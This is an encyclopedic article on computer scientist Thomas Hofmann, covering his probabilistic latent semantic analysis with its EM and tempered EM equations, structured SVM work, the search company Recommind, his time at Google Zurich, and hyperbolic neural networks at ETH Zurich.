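# Thomas Hofmann: from probabilistic latent semantic analysis and Google Zurich to ETH Zurich

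## Training in Bonn and the invention of probabilistic latent semantic analysis

Thomas Hofmann (born 1966) is a German computer scientist and professor of data analytics at ETH Zurich. In 1999 he introduced probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA), an early statistical method for finding the topics in a collection of texts without human labelling. He also co-founded the search company Recommind and was a director of engineering at Google Zurich from 2006 to 2014. A different Thomas Hofmann, a food chemist, has been president of the Technical University of Munich since 2019.

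### Bonn, MIT and Berkeley

Hofmann received his doctorate from the University of Bonn in 1997. His thesis, *Data Clustering and Beyond*, is about deterministic annealing, a technique for sorting data into groups. Joachim Buhmann was very probably the supervisor, since he and Hofmann were writing together about clustering in Bonn as early as 1993. Their early paper *Central and Pairwise Data Clustering by Competitive Neural Networks* treated clustering as an optimization problem over all the ways of assigning items to groups.

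That problem is hard because the number of possible groupings grows very rapidly as items are added, and a procedure that accepts only improvements will often stop at a mediocre grouping. Deterministic annealing starts with soft memberships, in which each item belongs to every group with some probability. A parameter analogous to temperature in physics controls how evenly those probabilities are spread. At a high temperature, each item belongs almost equally to every group. As the temperature falls, the probabilities become more concentrated until each item effectively belongs to one group. Hofmann later used the same temperature parameter for a different purpose in pLSA.

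Hofmann next held postdoctoral positions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of California at Berkeley and the International Computer Science Institute, also in Berkeley, according to the biography in *Google* (2007), a talk notice from the German science news service idw. ELLIS Alicante's profile, *Thomas Hoffmann* [sic], lists MIT's Center for Biological and Computational Learning and its AI Lab. At MIT he was still working with Buhmann on clustering. In *Active Data Clustering*, they dealt with data made up of comparisons between pairs of items. There are usually too few comparisons, so they proposed choosing each new one by how much information it should add.

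The papers that made Hofmann's name came out of Berkeley, where he had a fellowship from the German Academic Exchange Service. He published two of them in 1999, *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Indexing* at SIGIR, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on information retrieval. Both describe the same model, but the UAI paper has more on the statistics and the SIGIR paper has more on search, where the method is called pLSI.

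### Synonyms, ambiguous words and the older method

A search engine that only matches words fails in two ways. A search for "car" will miss an article that uses "automobile" throughout. Someone who types "segment" while looking for work on medical images will also get papers on speech recognition, where a segment is a stretch of sound. Linguists call the first problem synonymy and the second polysemy.

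Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which Scott Deerwester, Susan Dumais and colleagues set out in 1990, goes some way towards solving the first. It starts from a table with one row per document and one column per word, in which the entry n(d,w) is the number of times word w occurs in document d. Word order drops out entirely, a simplification with the name "bag of words". A standard operation from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, then factors the table N into three matrices:

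N = U Σ Vᵀ

The middle matrix Σ is diagonal, and its entries, the singular values, measure how much each direction contributes to the table. LSA keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. No other table of rank K comes closer to the original in squared error. Each document then has K coordinates instead of many thousands of word counts, and words that tend to occur with the same other words have vectors that point in roughly the same direction. Two documents can therefore be similar even if they have no word in common, so the "car" query can retrieve the "automobile" article.

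Hofmann had several complaints about latent semantic analysis. Squared error suits data with Gaussian noise, but the noise in word counts is far from Gaussian. The reduced table may contain negative entries, which cannot be counts or probabilities. The K directions have no obvious interpretation, and people chose K by rules of thumb. He kept the idea of a small hidden space but replaced the linear algebra with a probability model.

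### The model

pLSA accounts for each word occurrence in three steps. Pick a document d with probability P(d). Pick a topic z from that document's own mix of topics, with probability P(z|d). Then pick a word w from the topic, with probability P(w|z). A topic is nothing more than a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The topics are hidden: the data contain only the pairs (d,w), so the probability of a pair is a sum over all the topics that could have produced it. Bayes' rule turns this into a form that treats documents and words alike:

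P(d,w) = Σ_z P(z) P(d|z) P(w|z)

The model's key assumption is that once the topic is fixed, the choice of word no longer depends on the document. The model has far fewer topics than documents, and it can represent a document's vocabulary only through that document's mix of topics.

Hofmann did not present this mixture as new. He took it from his own earlier work with Jan Puzicha and Michael Jordan, where it had the name "aspect model", and also credited Lawrence Saul and Fernando Pereira. What he added was the link to LSA. Put the P(d|z) into one matrix, the P(w|z) into another and the P(z) on a diagonal between them, and the model has the same three-part shape as the singular value decomposition, with topic probabilities in the place of singular values. The difference lies in what counts as a good fit. LSA minimizes squared error, while pLSA maximizes the log-likelihood of the observed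 counts,

L = Σ_d Σ_w n(d,w) log P(d,w)

which is the same as bringing the model's word distributions as close as possible to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions.

It also differs from ordinary clustering, Hofmann's earlier subject. A clustering model puts a whole document into one group, so the group's word distribution has to cover everything in the document. In pLSA, some words in a document on hospital economics can come from a medical topic and others from a financial one.

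### Fitting the model

Maximizing L directly is awkward because each logarithm contains a sum over topics. If someone had written down which topic produced each word, the problem would reduce to counting. Expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure from the 1970s, gets around the missing information by alternating between two steps from a random start. The E-step uses the current probabilities to work out how likely each topic is to have produced a given word in a given document:

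P(z|d,w) = P(z) P(d|z) P(w|z) / Σ_z′ P(z′) P(d|z′) P(w|z′)

The M-step treats those posteriors as fractional counts and re-estimates everything from them:

P(w|z) = Σ_d n(d,w) P(z|d,w) / Σ_d,w′ n(d,w′) P(z|d,w′)

P(d|z) = Σ_w n(d,w) P(z|d,w) / Σ_d′,w n(d′,w) P(z|d′,w)

P(z) = Σ_d,w n(d,w) P(z|d,w) / R

where R is the total number of word occurrences in the collection. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it where it was, until the procedure settles at a local maximum, which need not be the best one overall.

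For example, suppose there are two topics, each with P(z) = 0.5, and the word has probability 0.4 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the document is equally probable under both topics, P(d|z) cancels. That leaves 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the first topic and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. If the word occurs ten times in the document, the M-step credits eight of those occurrences to the first topic and two to the second.

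The trouble with plain EM is overfitting. A model with many topics can raise the likelihood of the documents it was fitted to by reproducing their accidents, and its predictions for new text get worse. Hofmann's answer was tempered EM, which brings in the temperature from Bonn. It changes only the E-step, by raising the probabilities to a power β of at most 1:

P_β(z|d,w) = P(z) [P(d|z) P(w|z)]^β / Σ_z′ P(z′) [P(d|z′) P(w|z′)]^β

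With β = 1 this is ordinary EM. With β = 0.5 the two word probabilities in the example become √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32, a ratio of two to one where it had been four to one, and the posteriors soften from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33. The evidence of any single word counts for less. (This is the formula in the SIGIR paper. In the UAI paper Hofmann put P(z) inside the power too, which makes no difference here because the two topics are equally probable.)

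To choose β, Hofmann held out a tenth of the data. He ran ordinary EM until performance on the held-out data stopped improving, then lowered β by a constant factor and continued at that value until improvement stopped again. He repeated this until lowering β no longer helped. This reverses the Bonn annealing procedure, which starts hot and cools to avoid poor local solutions, because the model starts cold and is heated to prevent overfitting. Hofmann reported that his method was roughly 10 to 50 times faster than careful annealing, with no loss in performance on test data.

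### What the topics looked like

For one demonstration, Hofmann fitted 128 topics to the abstracts of 1,568 documents on clustering. Of the two topics most likely to produce the word "segment", one had "texture", "tissue" and "brain" among its top words, and the other had "speaker", "speech" and "signal". When "segment" appeared in an abstract about medical imaging, the image topic had a posterior probability of 0.951 and the speech topic 0.0001. In an abstract about identifying speakers, the figures were 0.025 and 0.867. The same word can therefore be read differently in each document, which LSA does not allow because it gives each word a single fixed position in its space.

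The SIGIR paper includes a search example using 15,862 broadcast news stories. Hofmann treated the query as a very short new document. He held the topics fixed and used EM to estimate only the query's topic mix, a step called "folding in". The query was "aid", "food", "medical", "people", "UN" and "war", and he tracked four topics, on Bosnia, Iraq, Rwanda and the Kobe earthquake. After one iteration the Rwanda topic had the highest weight, though the other three together had more than half. Further iterations shifted the weight towards Rwanda. On its own, "UN" would have been assigned to the Bosnia topic, but the other query words changed the topic mix, which changed the topic assigned to "UN".

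### The 1999 experiments

Hofmann tested the model first on prediction and then on search. He measured prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words from which the next one must be guessed, so lower is better. One data set was MED, a standard collection of 1,033 medical abstracts. The other was a set of adjective-noun pairs from the LOB corpus of English, where the task was to predict the noun from the adjective. On MED, a baseline that uses only overall word frequencies had a perplexity of 3,073, compared with 1,647 for LSA and 936 for pLSA. On the LOB pairs, the baseline had a perplexity of 1,316, compared with 632 for LSA and 547 for pLSA.

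The gap on MED is large, but perplexity favors pLSA, which maximizes likelihood, because perplexity is computed from likelihood. LSA produces no probabilities, so Hofmann had to use a conversion from other researchers to measure its perplexity. Search is a fairer comparison because neither method optimizes for it.

For that he used MED again and three more collections of abstracts: CRAN (1,400, on aeronautics), CACM (3,204, from a computing journal) and CISI (1,460, on library science). Each comes with queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. The score is precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, averaged over nine levels of recall from 10% to 90%. Hofmann tried two versions of pLSI. One compares the topic mix of the query with the topic mix of each document. The other uses the topics to smooth each document's word distribution and then compares words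 as usual. He ran everything twice, first on raw word counts and then on counts weighted by inverse document frequency (idf), the usual search-engine method of discounting words that occur in many documents.

| Average precision, % | MED | CRAN | CACM | CISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, word matching | 44.3 | 29.9 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Raw counts, LSA | 51.7 | 28.7 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Raw counts, pLSI (topic mixes) | 63.9 | 35.1 | 22.9 | 18.8 |
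| Raw counts, pLSI (smoothed words) | 63.1 | 32.8 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| With idf, word matching | 49.0 | 35.2 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| With idf, LSA | 64.6 | 38.7 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| With idf, pLSI (topic mixes) | 63.2 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 23.1 |
| With idf, pLSI (smoothed words) | 69.5 | 38.9 | 25.3 | 23.3 |

On raw counts, pLSI easily does best, and LSA does worse than plain word matching on two of the four collections. Hofmann explained that very frequent words dominate the squared error, so LSA needs some damping of the counts before it works at all. Damping removes most of LSA's disadvantage. The topic-mix version of pLSI then falls slightly behind LSA on MED and CRAN, while the smoothed version stays ahead on all four collections, by almost five points on MED but only 0.2 on CRAN. Hofmann printed only the raw-count results in the UAI paper, so someone who read only that paper would overestimate pLSI's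 margin.

Some of Hofmann's other choices favoured LSA, if anything. He reported the best result for each method, choosing from LSA dimensions between 32 and 512 in steps of 8, but from only five sizes of pLSA model. Every score for both methods included ordinary word matching, in proportions he had set roughly by hand. Averaging over several pLSI models of different sizes improved results further, raising the smoothed version's score on MED to 72.1.

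Tempering mattered a good deal. On CRAN, when Hofmann fitted a model by plain maximum likelihood (β = 1), retrieval was worse than with no model.

### The objection from latent Dirichlet allocation

In his UAI paper, Hofmann thanked Michael Jordan and Andrew Ng, among others, for discussions. Four years later, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) published *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, which largely displaced Hofmann's paper. They called pLSI "a useful step toward probabilistic modeling of text" but argued that it was incomplete.

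Blei and colleagues objected that d in pLSA is only an index into the list of training documents. The model has a topic mix P(z|d) for each document on that list but no rule for generating one for a new document, so it gives no natural way to calculate how probable a new document is. Because each training document has its own topic mix, the number of parameters also grows linearly with the number of documents. With k topics, V words in the vocabulary and M training documents, pLSA has kV + kM parameters. Blei and colleagues trained on 90% of a newswire collection of 16,333 articles and 23,075 distinct words. At 100 topics, pLSA would need about 2.3 million parameters for the topics and another 1.5 million for the documents.

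Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats a document's topic mix θ as a random quantity. For each document, the model draws θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. For each word, it then draws a topic from θ and the word from that topic. The same process generates new documents. With k topics and a vocabulary of V words, LDA has k + kV parameters, regardless of the number of documents.

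To show the overfitting, Blei and colleagues computed the perplexity of held-out newswire articles under pLSI by averaging over the topic mixes of the training documents. It was 7,052 with two topics, 63,800 with ten and about 13 million with 200. These very high figures depend on requiring every new article to have the same topic mix as some article in the training set. Hofmann never proposed that requirement and instead folded new documents in. Blei and colleagues also tried folding in, though they noted that it gives pLSI an unfair advantage by refitting part of the model to the test data. LDA still had consistently lower perplexity, both on the newswire articles and on a collection of scientific abstracts. Blei and colleagues also cited work from 2001 in which overfitting occurred even with tempering.

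In the same year, Mark Girolami and Ata Kabán showed that pLSI is LDA with a uniform Dirichlet prior and a single best estimate of each topic mix θ. The Dirichlet density is proportional to the product of the terms θ_i^(α_i − 1). A uniform prior sets every α_i to 1, which makes all the exponents zero and the density the same for every possible mix. The most probable θ given a document (the maximum a posteriori estimate) is then the θ that maximizes the likelihood, which is what Hofmann's EM searches for.

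This equivalence answers the first half of the objection. pLSA does have a generative model for new documents, in which all topic mixes are equally likely beforehand, and folding in is a legitimate way to estimate a document's mix under that model, though Blei and colleagues had called it a heuristic. The second half holds up better. LDA averages over all the topic mixes a document might have and learns from the data which mixes are common, while pLSA uses a single estimate for each document and treats all mixes as equally likely in advance. That estimate can be badly wrong for a short document, and the equivalence does not change this. It does show that the disagreement is smaller than it looked in 2003, since the two methods share a model and differ in how much uncertainty they include in the calculation.

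### Later standing

Hofmann's fullest treatment of the method is *Unsupervised Learning by Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (Hofmann, 2001), a journal article from his next post, at Brown University. He had already begun to apply the model to recommendations, and it was later used in commercial search software.

Later researchers found that pLSA is also equivalent to non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Hong's tutorial *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (2012), which derives the EM steps line by line, lists this equivalence next to the one with LDA. The equivalence returns pLSA to the linear algebra Hofmann had moved away from, but with a non-negativity constraint that LSA lacked. *Revisiting Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (2024), a review from the University of Deusto in Bilbao, bases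 much of its case for the method on this link, and describes extensions to continuous data and uses in image analysis and bioinformatics. It also notes that EM converges slowly and may stop at a poor solution, and that the posteriors fill a three-way array of documents, words and topics that takes up a lot of memory. In 1999 Hofmann had found the computing time roughly comparable to that of a singular value decomposition, but his test collections held a few thousand abstracts at most.

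In 2017 *SIGIR Forum*, the newsletter of the information retrieval group, reprinted Hofmann's SIGIR paper for the conference's 40th anniversary. The group had started a Test of Time Award in 2014 for papers with a long-lasting influence on the field, but only papers 10 to 12 years old were eligible, which excluded everything from before 2002. To make up for that, a committee under Keith van Rijsbergen reviewed papers from 1978 to 2001, and the special issue collected its choices (SIGIR, 2017). The committee drew on citation counts and nominations from the community, and teams of three graded each candidate. SIGIR reports that the committee made 30 awards from a pool of 59 papers. Hofmann's paper is on pages 211 to 218 of SIGIR Forum's *July (Special Issue) 2017* (2017), which also contains a 1988 paper on LSA by George Furnas, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues.

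## Brown University, Recommind, Darmstadt and Google Zurich, 1999 to 2014

In 1999, the year of the two pLSA papers, Hofmann became an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He was promoted to associate professor in 2004, according to idw, and received tenure the same year, according to ELLIS Alicante. He also left for Germany that year.

Academic Tree, a database of academics and their doctoral students, lists him as the adviser of two Brown doctorates, Yasemin Altun's in 2005 and Stuart Andrews's in 2007, both finished after he had left. He worked with Altun and Ioannis Tsochantaridis, both at Brown, and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University on structured prediction, which means learning to output a whole object, such as a sequence of tags or a parse tree, instead of a single label.

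### Scoring whole structures

An ordinary classifier chooses from a short list of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Marking the part of speech of every word in a sentence is harder because the tags depend on each other. After "the", for example, a noun is much more likely than a verb. Ten words with five possible tags each allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 complete taggings, far too many for a standard method to treat each one as a separate class.

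Hofmann, Tsochantaridis and Altun presented a first approach at a workshop in 2002. The version with Joachims followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2004, where Tsochantaridis, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machine Learning for Interdependent and Structured Output Spaces*, proposed computing features from the input and the output together. The fullest account is by Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*. Their scoring function is

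F(x,y;w) = ⟨w, Ψ(x,y)⟩

where x is the input, y a candidate output, Ψ(x,y) a list of feature values for the pair and w a list of weights, one per feature. The angle brackets mean that each feature value is multiplied by its weight and the results added up. The prediction is the y with the highest score. In parsing, for example, Ψ can count how often each grammar rule occurs in a candidate tree, so that a tree's score is the sum of the weights of its rules. In tagging, some features pair a word with its tag and others pair a tag with the next one.

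The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method from the 1960s, finds the highest-scoring tagging without going through all 9,765,625. It moves through the sentence from left to right and keeps, for each of the five tags, only the best partial tagging that ends in that tag. Each move to the next word takes 25 comparisons (five old tags by five new ones), so a ten-word sentence, which has nine moves, takes 225. This works because each feature involves only one word or two neighboring tags.

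### A margin that grows with the error

The weights have to come from training examples, each an input x_i with its correct output y_i. The group started from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates the right answer from the wrong ones by as wide a gap in score as possible. A fixed gap treats all wrong answers alike, although a tagging with one mistake is obviously better than one with six. Tsochantaridis and colleagues therefore brought in a loss Δ(y_i,y), a number for how bad it is to output y when y_i is correct. One of their formulations requires, for every training example and every possible output,

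⟨w, Ψ(x_i,y_i)⟩ − ⟨w, Ψ(x_i,y)⟩ ≥ Δ(y_i,y) − ξ_i

The left side is the lead of the correct output over y. The slack ξ_i, which cannot be negative, is the amount by which example i may fall short. Training looks for the weights that minimize

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_i ξ_i

with n the number of examples and C a constant that sets how much shortfalls count against large weights.

If the loss is the number of wrong tags and the correct tagging of a sentence scores 20, a tagging with one wrong tag should score at least 1 point lower. One that scores 18.5 meets this requirement, since it is 1.5 points lower. A tagging with six wrong tags should score at least 6 points lower, but one that scores 16 is only 4 points lower, so the slack for this sentence must be at least 2.

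The slacks also put an upper bound on the model's errors on its training data. If the model outputs a wrong y, then y scores at least as high as the correct output, so the left side of the constraint is zero or less. The constraint can then hold only if ξ_i is at least as large as the loss. Reducing the average slack therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss.

Ben Taskar, Carlos Guestrin and Daphne Koller, who had independently developed a maximum-margin method for structured outputs, introduced margin scaling for the case where the loss counts wrong labels. Tsochantaridis and colleagues extended it to any loss but were concerned that an output the model is unlikely to confuse with the correct one could still affect training. In the example, the tagging with six errors determines the penalty even though it is already well behind the correct one. Their alternative keeps the required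 lead at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the loss. The six-error tagging then adds no penalty if the correct one leads it by 4, but a lead of 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.5 × 6 = 3. Their concern is reasonable, though the two versions performed almost equally well in their parsing experiment.

### Why few constraints are needed

Each ten-word sentence in the training set has 9,765,624 constraints, one for every wrong tagging, which is too many for a standard solver to handle. The group's algorithm starts with none of them. For each training example, it finds the output that violates its constraint the most. This search is nearly the same as prediction. When the loss counts wrong tags, the Viterbi algorithm can do it by adding one point for every wrong tag. If the violation exceeds the current slack plus a small tolerance ε, the algorithm adds that constraint to a working set and recomputes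 the weights. It stops when a full pass through the examples adds nothing. At that point the worst remaining violation is within ε, so all the others are too, including those of the millions of constraints the algorithm never examined individually.

This would be little help if the algorithm added millions of constraints before it stopped. Tsochantaridis and colleagues proved that it cannot, using the dual problem, a companion maximization whose value never exceeds the minimum of the original one. The dual value starts at zero. It can never rise above CΔ̄, where Δ̄ is the largest possible loss, because setting all the weights to zero already achieves that figure in the original problem. Every added constraint raises the dual value by at least the smaller of Cε/2n and ε²/8R², where R is a limit on how far apart the features of a correct and a wrong output can be. Dividing the ceiling by the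 smallest step gives the maximum number of constraints:

max { 2nΔ̄/ε, 8CΔ̄R²/ε² }

The number of possible outputs does not appear in it. Longer sentences still make the problem harder because they increase R, but the growth is polynomial, whereas the number of taggings grows exponentially.

In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer constraints than the theoretical limit. In a parsing experiment with 4,098 training sentences, it ended up with between 7,117 and 8,043 constraints, or about two per sentence. The limit for the variant used in that experiment, which squares the slack, was above 40 million.

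### What the experiments found

That experiment used *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words, 163 of them for testing. The measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted tree nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the parser finds. A probabilistic grammar, which weights each rule by how often it occurs in the training trees, scored 86.0. The new method scored 86.2 when its loss function treated every wrong tree as equally wrong, and 88.5 when the loss was 1 − F1. All three used the same grammar rules, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on the measure used in the test. Training with the F1 loss took 3.4 hours of computing time, compared with 1.2 hours for the cruder loss and almost none for the probabilistic grammar.

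Another test was to find the names of people, places and organizations in 300 sentences of Spanish news. The error rate was 9.36% for a hidden Markov model, the usual generative method for sequences, and 5.08% for the new method. Tsochantaridis and colleagues credited the large margin, but conditional random fields, which John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira had published in 2001, reached 5.17% without one. The reported spread around the new method's error rate was about 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.09 points is weak evidence that the margin helped. The much larger gap to the hidden Markov model is better evidence that both newer methods improved on it.

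The generative approach had fewer errors in one case, once it had enough training data. The task was to match artificial sequences with altered copies of themselves. After one training example, the new method had an error rate of 47.0%, compared with 74.3% for a generative model. After 80 examples, the generative model's error rate was 1.9% and the new method's was 2.8%. This may be because the group had produced the sequences with a random process much like the one the generative model assumes.

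They also sorted 1,710 patent documents into 160 groups of the International Patent Classification, using a loss that depended on how far apart the predicted and correct groups were in the classification tree. With four training documents per group, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.7% and the average loss fell from 1.36 to 1.21. They prepared the text with MindServer, a search engine made by Hofmann's company.

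### Recommind and the move to users and items

Hofmann co-founded that company, Recommind, while he was at Brown. ELLIS Alicante and the IT History Society date the founding to 2000, but Coursalytics' *Thomas Hofmann*, a profile on a site for executive courses, gives 2001. Kennet's *Robert Tennant*, a page from one of Recommind's investors, also places the "early formation of the business" in 2001. Bob Tennant was chief executive from that point and the only investor before Kennet. He had previously co-founded a maker of web browsers for phones, which Sun Microsystems bought in 1998. Hofmann was chief scientist but had left that post by June 2007.

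The company's name recalls another use of pLSA, recommending items to users. In 1999 Hofmann and Jan Puzicha, his co-author on the aspect model, adapted it for this purpose by replacing documents with users and words with items such as films or research papers, so that the hidden topics became hidden interests. The model learns from a record of who looked at what, without any information about what the items contain. The system then recommends the items each user is most likely to choose among those they have not yet seen.

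Suppose a reader's interests are 70% machine learning and 30% databases. Paper A has a probability of 0.010 under machine learning and zero under databases, and paper B has 0.002 and 0.020. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.010 = 0.0070 for paper A and 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.020 = 0.0074 for paper B, so B ranks first. A clustering method that put this reader wholly in the machine learning group would have given A five times the probability of B.

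This is difficult because most users have seen almost none of the items. In *Probabilistic Models for Unified Collaborative and Content-Based Recommendation in Sparse-Data Environments*, Popescul, Ungar and colleagues tested the model on five months of visits in 2000 to ResearchIndex, an online library of computer science papers. The log covered 33,050 users and 177,232 documents, but only 0.01% of the possible user-document pairs occurred in it. Even among the 1,000 most active users and the 5,000 documents they opened most, only 0.38% did. On this denser part of the data, the model's predictions for new visits began to get worse after one or two rounds of EM, whether it had 3 hidden interests or 50. Tempered EM, Hofmann's remedy for overfitting, only kept the predictions about as good as they were at the random starting point.

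To test whether the library's data caused the overfitting, Popescul and colleagues created a simple artificial dataset with three separate groups of readers, each with its own 300 papers. Below a density of 1.5%, the model still overfitted from the first round. Connecting users with the words in the papers they had opened, instead of with the papers themselves, raised the density from 0.38% to almost 9%, and EM then worked. This kind of recommender was therefore most useful when the items were texts, which made it similar to search again.

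Recommind's business was search inside organizations. Its platform was called Context Optimized Relevancy Engine, a name that points to the problem Hofmann had worked on in Berkeley. The IT History Society lists BMW, AstraZeneca and the US Department of Energy among Recommind's customers, as well as the law firms Clifford Chance, Morgan Lewis, White & Case and WilmerHale. Lawyers became an important market because of electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must search its own files and hand over whatever is relevant. An opponent can object if a search misses a memo because the memo used a different word.

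By the time it was sold, Recommind was mainly a legal technology company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenText Acquires Recommind for $163M* (2016) describes its main product, Axcelerate, as software for e-discovery review and analysis. A newer product, Perceptiv, extracted data from the legal agreements behind financial derivatives. OpenText, a Canadian maker of business software, announced the purchase on June 1, 2016, at a price of $163 million, and expected Recommind to bring in $70 million to $80 million a year. When the deal closed on July 20, the price was about $170.1 million. In its preliminary accounts, OpenText valued Recommind's customer relationships at $51.9 million, about twice the $24.8 million it assigned to the company's technology.

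### Darmstadt, 2004 to 2006

In Darmstadt, Hofmann was a full professor of computer science at the Technical University and also directed the Institute for Integrated Publication and Information Systems (IPSI), part of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organization for applied research. idw's *Stabübergabe am Fraunhofer IPSI* records that he succeeded Erich Neuhold at IPSI. The long paper on structured prediction came out in September 2005, while Hofmann was in Darmstadt. By then the Brown group had scattered, with Altun at the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago and Tsochantaridis already at Google.

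### Google Zurich, 2006 to 2014

In July 2006 Hofmann joined Google in Zurich as a director of engineering, and he was one of several site leads there. Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Thomas HOFMANN*, a speaker's CV from these years, lists his scientific interests as machine learning, information retrieval and computer vision. The area he directed at Google is less well documented. Coursalytics lists him as director of engineering for the research department of Google Switzerland, and by 2011 his title was Director of Engineering, Commerce and Research.

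On June 26, 2007, Hofmann spoke at the Technical University of Munich on "Delivering Relevant Search Results on a Global Scale". According to the announcement on idw, he planned to discuss how to make sense of queries, evaluate a ranking, and counter people who try to defeat the ranking algorithms, among other problems. People try this, according to the announcement, because a change in the order of results can shift revenue between businesses around the world.

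Four years later, on June 7, 2011, he gave the Maurice Lubbock Memorial Lecture to engineers at Oxford. SOUE News, the newsletter of the Society of Oxford University Engineers, covered it in some detail in *The 37th Maurice Lubbock Memorial Lecture, 7 June 2011*. Google was then handling about a billion searches a day, and the web had around a trillion addresses.

No system can read the whole web afresh for each query, so Google built an index in advance, with an ordered list of the documents that contain each search term. It spread this index over many computers, with several identical copies in case machines failed, and stored the documents on a separate set. If someone had recently made the same query, the system reused the results. Otherwise about 1,000 computers worked on the query in parallel, and the answer typically took 200 milliseconds. Suggestions for completing a half-typed query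 had to appear within 20 to 30 milliseconds, and a filter first removed any that might offend.

Hofmann described web search as an arms race with spammers, who were producing around a million pages an hour. Google's defenses included PageRank, the algorithm the company began with. It ranks a page higher if many pages link to it, and links from high-ranking pages count for more. The newsletter's claim that PageRank depends on how long people look at a page is wrong. Spammers responded to PageRank by creating pages that link to each other, and Google kept its countermeasures secret.

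In the lecture, Hofmann explained how Google decided what to change. An engineer first tried an idea on particular cases in what Hofmann called a "sandbox", and an external panel judged the results. If they were promising, Google tested the change on a small sample of its real traffic before adopting the idea or sending it back. In 2010 the company adopted 516 of about 23,000 ideas, or roughly one in 45. Google could also watch what users did with the results, which Hofmann's fixed test collections of 1999 had not allowed.

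He also spoke about products outside web search. Product Search, the closest to the "commerce" in his title, found the cheapest seller of an item, and Google was extending it to show whether a particular shop had the item in stock. He mentioned a translation system with 60 languages and very detailed scans of paintings from 17 museums.

Hofmann left Google Zurich at the beginning of 2014 to return to academic work. The site kept growing, and *Zurich calling* (Warnking, 2017) reported that by January 2017 it had over 2,000 employees and was Google's largest development center outside the United States. The machine learning group there that Google named its Europe research team dates only from June 2016.

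## Research and students at ETH Zurich since 2014

In April 2014 Hofmann became full professor of data analytics in the Department of Computer Science at ETH Zurich. In the interview *The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2020), he said that universities cannot compete with large companies in commercial applications but can lay the foundations for better models, which he thought companies would not do. Researchers can train gigantic models on huge amounts of data without properly understanding how or why they work.

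Coursalytics lists his research areas as machine learning, data analytics, natural language understanding and information retrieval. The papers described here from his group, the Data Analytics Lab, are mostly about neural networks.

### Networks in curved space

An ordinary neural network represents a word or a sentence as a point in flat space, which has too little room for a tree. If every node has two children, there are 2^d nodes at depth d, but the circumference of a circle grows only in proportion to its radius. In hyperbolic space, which curves like a saddle at every point, the circumference grows exponentially. If each level of the tree is one unit further from the center, the 1,024 nodes at level ten share a circumference of about 63 units in a flat plane, or 0.06 units each. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the circumference is about 69,000 units, or nearly 68 per node.

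Earlier researchers had embedded taxonomies in hyperbolic space with very good results. They had also shown that two hyperbolic dimensions are enough for some trees that cannot fit into flat space of any dimension without distorting the distances. But it was hard to do anything further with the embedded points, because the usual network layers had no hyperbolic versions. *Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) introduced hyperbolic versions of these layers.

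They worked in the Poincaré ball, which contains all points less than 1 from the center and measures distance by

d(x,y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

By this measure, a point at 0.5 is 1.1 units from the center, one at 0.9 is 2.9 units away, one at 0.99 is 5.3 units away, and the edge is infinitely far away.

Ordinary addition fails here, since 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 lies outside the ball. Ganea and colleagues used Möbius addition, written ⊕, whose result always stays inside the ball. For two points on a line through the center, it gives (x + y)/(1 + xy), so 0.6 ⊕ 0.6 is about 0.88. Speeds in the same direction add by the same formula in special relativity, which keeps the total below the speed of light.

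To multiply a point by a matrix of weights W, they move it to the flat space that touches the ball at the center, multiply there and move the result back. The two maps are

log₀(y) = artanh(‖y‖) y/‖y‖ and exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

A whole layer, as *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) restates it, turns a point h into h′ in two steps:

m = exp₀(W log₀(h)) ⊕ exp₀(b)

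h′ = exp₀(σ(log₀(m)))

where b is a list of constants that the network learns and σ is the usual nonlinear function. The Möbius addition is essential. Without it, every exponential map would cancel the logarithmic map that follows, and the stack would reduce to an ordinary flat network with a conversion at each end.

Ganea and colleagues also derived hyperbolic versions of a classifier and of recurrent networks. The classifier scores each class by a point's distance from a curved dividing surface, and the recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time. All their formulas contain a curvature parameter, and when it is zero they become the usual formulas for flat space.

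They tested the networks on two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and recognizing a corrupted copy of a sentence's opening. The hyperbolic networks did as well as the flat ones or better, although the tools for optimizing in curved space were still limited. The earlier results on taxonomies were stronger, perhaps because a sentence is only partly tree-like.

Later researchers used the same algebra in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks++* (2020) and applied the Poincaré ball to networks that process graphs in *sHGCN* (2025).

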